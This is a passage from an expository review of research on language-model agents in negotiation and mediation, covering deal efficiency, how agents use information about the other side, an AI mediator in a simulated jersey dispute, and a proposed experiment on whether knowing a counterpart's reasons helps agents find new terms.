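In 123 sales of one type of car, the final price correlated strongly with the first price proposed and only weakly with how much either side cared about price. A seller who cares a lot about price should be able to get more money by giving way on other terms, so the weak correlation suggests that the agents missed such trades. The opening prices were not assigned experimentally, so the strong correlation does not prove that they determined the final prices.

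Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to plan a trade before every offer by naming something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package combining them. Among informed Qwen agents, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. Their average distance from the nearest efficient contract was 0.058 with the plan and 0.053 without it.

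In one negotiation, the buyer proposed a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller offered to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller's removed the higher allowance that the buyer had asked for in return for the down payment.

Information alone made the deals more efficient. When both sides had it, the average distance fell from 0.084 to 0.053. The agents therefore made some use of each other's preferences, even though the side that received the information did not reliably benefit.

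### Do more capable models bargain better?

Newer versions have since replaced Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, as well as the four small OpenAI models that *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared with people: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. In the paper's task, a buyer would pay up to $235,000 for a house and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. People typically settled halfway, at $230,000. When two copies of GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini negotiated, they typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. The other two models settled at about $226,300 and $228,500.

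Listening and sympathetic questioning made up 30% of the strategies people used, but less than 5% of those used by each model. In this task, asking questions could not have increased the total gain, which is $10,000 at any price between the two limits. Shah and colleagues concluded that better models do not negotiate better, but four small models are weak evidence for that.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested a wider range of models, nine from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba at three levels of capability. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The quantity determined the total profit, and the payment divided it between them.

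In the 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the maximum profit. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, while ideally rational negotiators would have needed 1.25. The strongest models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) achieved 98.9% of the maximum and never accepted a contract that lost money. The weakest achieved 91.0% and accepted such contracts 19.2% of the time.

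More capable models thus created more value, but they had an easier problem than the car dealers. Their instructions included the formulas for both sides' profits, so each side's interests were known and only the level of demand was secret. Liang and Xu also found that the buyer's share of the profit averaged 40% with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The sellers' generosity in the car study may therefore partly reflect how Qwen models bargain, although DeepSeek-R1's sellers also made concessions.

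Results from real sales are similar. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to trade, and Claude agents then bargained on their behalf. Liang and Xu report that the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less.

### Guesses and certainties

In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why models fall short. They had 13 models bargain over a price with a program that followed fixed rules. The program had a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a bargaining stance, such as conciliatory or aggressive. Because the researchers knew the rules, they could calculate a near-optimal strategy and compare each model with it.

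They then gave some of the models extra help. In one condition, the model received the best possible estimate of the hidden facts at each stage, and in another it received the facts themselves. Their figures imply that the facts closed this much of the gap between each model and the near-optimal strategy:

| Model | Share of the gap closed by revealing the facts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 131% |
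| Grok 4.20 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 could exceed 100% because the calculated strategy was an approximation. GPT-4o-mini, like the car dealers, had the information but gained little from it. The stronger models could use the facts once they had them. But with the best estimate, Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of the gap, and real negotiators usually have to rely on estimates.

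All 13 models also did worse when the program's messages revealed its stance, though the difference was small for some. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a warm tone led the models to concede too much. However, their task had only one issue. An agent that knows a seller's lowest price can just offer slightly more, whereas one that knows ten preferences still has to work out which terms to exchange.

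Newer models still have difficulty with deals that have several terms. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models in simulated purchases. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 42.3, followed by GPT-5.4 with 35.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 34.8. The agents usually agreed within a few rounds, but even the best scores were far below the maximum because the agents did not make full use of possible trade-offs.

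### When exact knowledge shrinks the total

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including the much newer GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one task, two copies of a model exchanged units of two resources. Each copy knew what a unit of each resource was worth to it. In some conditions, both also learned which resource the other preferred, or exactly how much the other valued each one. The table shows the share of the maximum total gain that four of the models achieved.

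| Model | Knows which resource the other prefers | Knows the other's exact valuations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

More information can reduce the two sides' total gain. Suppose Nadia has two loads of bricks and Tom has two loads of timber. A load of bricks is worth $5 to her and $55 to him. A load of timber is worth $95 to her and $45 to him. If they swap everything, Nadia gains $180 and Tom gains $20. But if Tom knows her valuations, he can offer one load of timber for both loads of bricks. He then gains $65, and Nadia will probably accept because she still gains $85. The total falls from $200 to $150.

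GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 made more counter-offers of this kind when they had exact valuations. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to make them, exact valuations raised the second GPT-6 Sol agent's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total and lowered the first agent's by 22.5%. Unlike Cosentino and colleagues' sellers, these agents could use this knowledge to their own advantage, though the other side lost more than they gained.

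With ten resources, all ten models proposed better trades when they had exact valuations, and nine reached better outcomes. GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. Ten resources allow far more possible trades, so knowing which resource the other side prefers is less likely to be enough. This part of the study used variations on only six basic markets.

Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact valuations to a third copy of the model and asked it to propose the trade with the largest total gain. For the four models tested, the proposed trades came close to the maximum gain. The models could therefore use the valuations when acting as a neutral party, even though the same information made them bargain less efficiently as negotiators.

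### Mediating a quarrel over a jersey

A mediator also has to deal with anger. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) uses a scenario from KODIS, an open collection of simulated disputes that Hale and other colleagues had created. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and wants a refund, believing the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can negotiate over the refund, the two reviews and apologies.

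In the experiment, 164 people played the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Each seller divided 100 points among the issues according to how much each one mattered to them. The average seller gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to getting the buyer's review removed, while the buyer always gave 57 to the refund. If the seller gave a full refund and the buyer removed the review, the buyer would get at least 57 points and the average seller at least 30. If either walked away, both would get nothing.

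Each dispute had either no mediator, an untrained human mediator recruited online, or an AI mediator. The AI mediator used GPT-5-mini to choose when to step in and GPT-5 to write the messages. Both kinds of mediator could see how the buyer and seller had assigned their points.

| | No mediator | Human mediator | AI mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 59 | 50 | 55 |
| Ended without agreement | 54% | 58% | 47% |
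| Share of opportunities in which the mediator suggested a trade-off | – | 7% | 38% |

The differences in agreement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Hale and Gratch tested for a difference in joint gains only between the two kinds of mediator. The AI's advantage tended to grow as the parties' priorities differed more, which leaves more room for trades, but this trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The experiment therefore does not show that an AI mediator produces better agreements than no mediator.

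The evidence for a calming effect is stronger. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages averaged 0.24 before the AI mediator stepped in and 0.18 afterwards. Negative emotion did not fall significantly with human mediators, or in unmediated disputes at the points where GPT-5-mini would have stepped in. GPT-4.1 scored the messages, and its scores agreed moderately with human ratings for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but not for fear (0.03).

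Any joint gains could have come from calming the sellers, suggesting trades or both, and Hale and Gratch acknowledge that they didn't test which. Both the AI and the human mediators could see each party's points, so they didn't need to draw out the parties' priorities. The AI still asked more questions than the human mediators, which may have helped the parties understand each other. The human mediators seldom suggested a trade, although they could earn a bonus for finding joint gains.

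Researchers could separate the explanations by randomly assigning disputes to mediators that only acknowledge feelings, only suggest trades, do both or do neither. Hiding the points from half of the mediators would show whether they can work out the parties' priorities without them.

Some of the AI mediator's suggestions went beyond the listed issues. One included a 20% store credit, and another had the buyer pay to return the jersey. The scores covered only the refund, reviews and apologies, so they could not show whether these extra terms made anyone better off.

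### Separating reasons from weights

The third ability, finding terms nobody had listed, is therefore the hardest to assess. Neither *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* nor Anantaprayoon and colleagues' study of opposed personas measured what its new proposals were worth to each side.

None of these studies gave some agents the other side's reasons and others only the weights. A brief search for a study from 2025 or 2026 that did so found none. Researchers could run the piano-sale experiment with language models instead of human buyers. Ruth's side would be a program with fixed rules, like Zhang and colleagues', and the model under test would negotiate for Omar with one of four sets of information about her:

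| What Omar's agent knows about Ruth | Best deal this should suggest | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only her offers | Month-end collection, splitting the difference on price | $200 |
| Friday is worth $150 more to her | Friday collection at a lower price | $290 |
| The same figure, and her mother needs the spare room on Saturday | Piano in the hallway until the end of the month | $330 |
| The same figure, and builders are replacing every floor in the house on Saturday | Friday collection at a lower price | $290 |

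The third and fourth conditions give equally urgent reasons, but the hallway solves the problem only in the third. If agents proposed the hallway more often in the third condition than in the second and fourth, they would be using what the reason implies, not just responding to a longer or more sympathetic description.

The agents must be free to propose any term in their own words. Ruth's program would value the hallway by a rule fixed in advance, such as the value of a clear spare room minus $20 for the nuisance. Judges who did not know the experimental condition could score terms the researchers had not foreseen. Like Erdogan and colleagues, the researchers should record the best proposal as well as the final deal, because an agent might propose the hallway but fail to get agreement. They should also measure the total gain separately from each side's share, as *PieArena* (2026) does, to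 see whether telling Omar's agent about the mother costs Ruth money.

A second version would put the hallway on the list of issues from the start. If knowing the reason helped only when the hallway was not listed, its main benefit would be suggesting new terms. In another version, the agent would learn only that Ruth puts her family before money, which would test whether knowing a value without a goal leads to new proposals.

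If telling the agent Ruth's reason raised the share of negotiations in which it proposed the hallway from 20% to 40%, about 80 independent negotiations per condition would probably be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would need many newly written scenarios, since models have probably seen the story of the sisters and the orange many times. They could also test an agent that has to ask for the reason to learn it. Shah and colleagues' models seldom asked that kind of question, so an agent that uses Ruth's reason well when told it might never discover it on its own.
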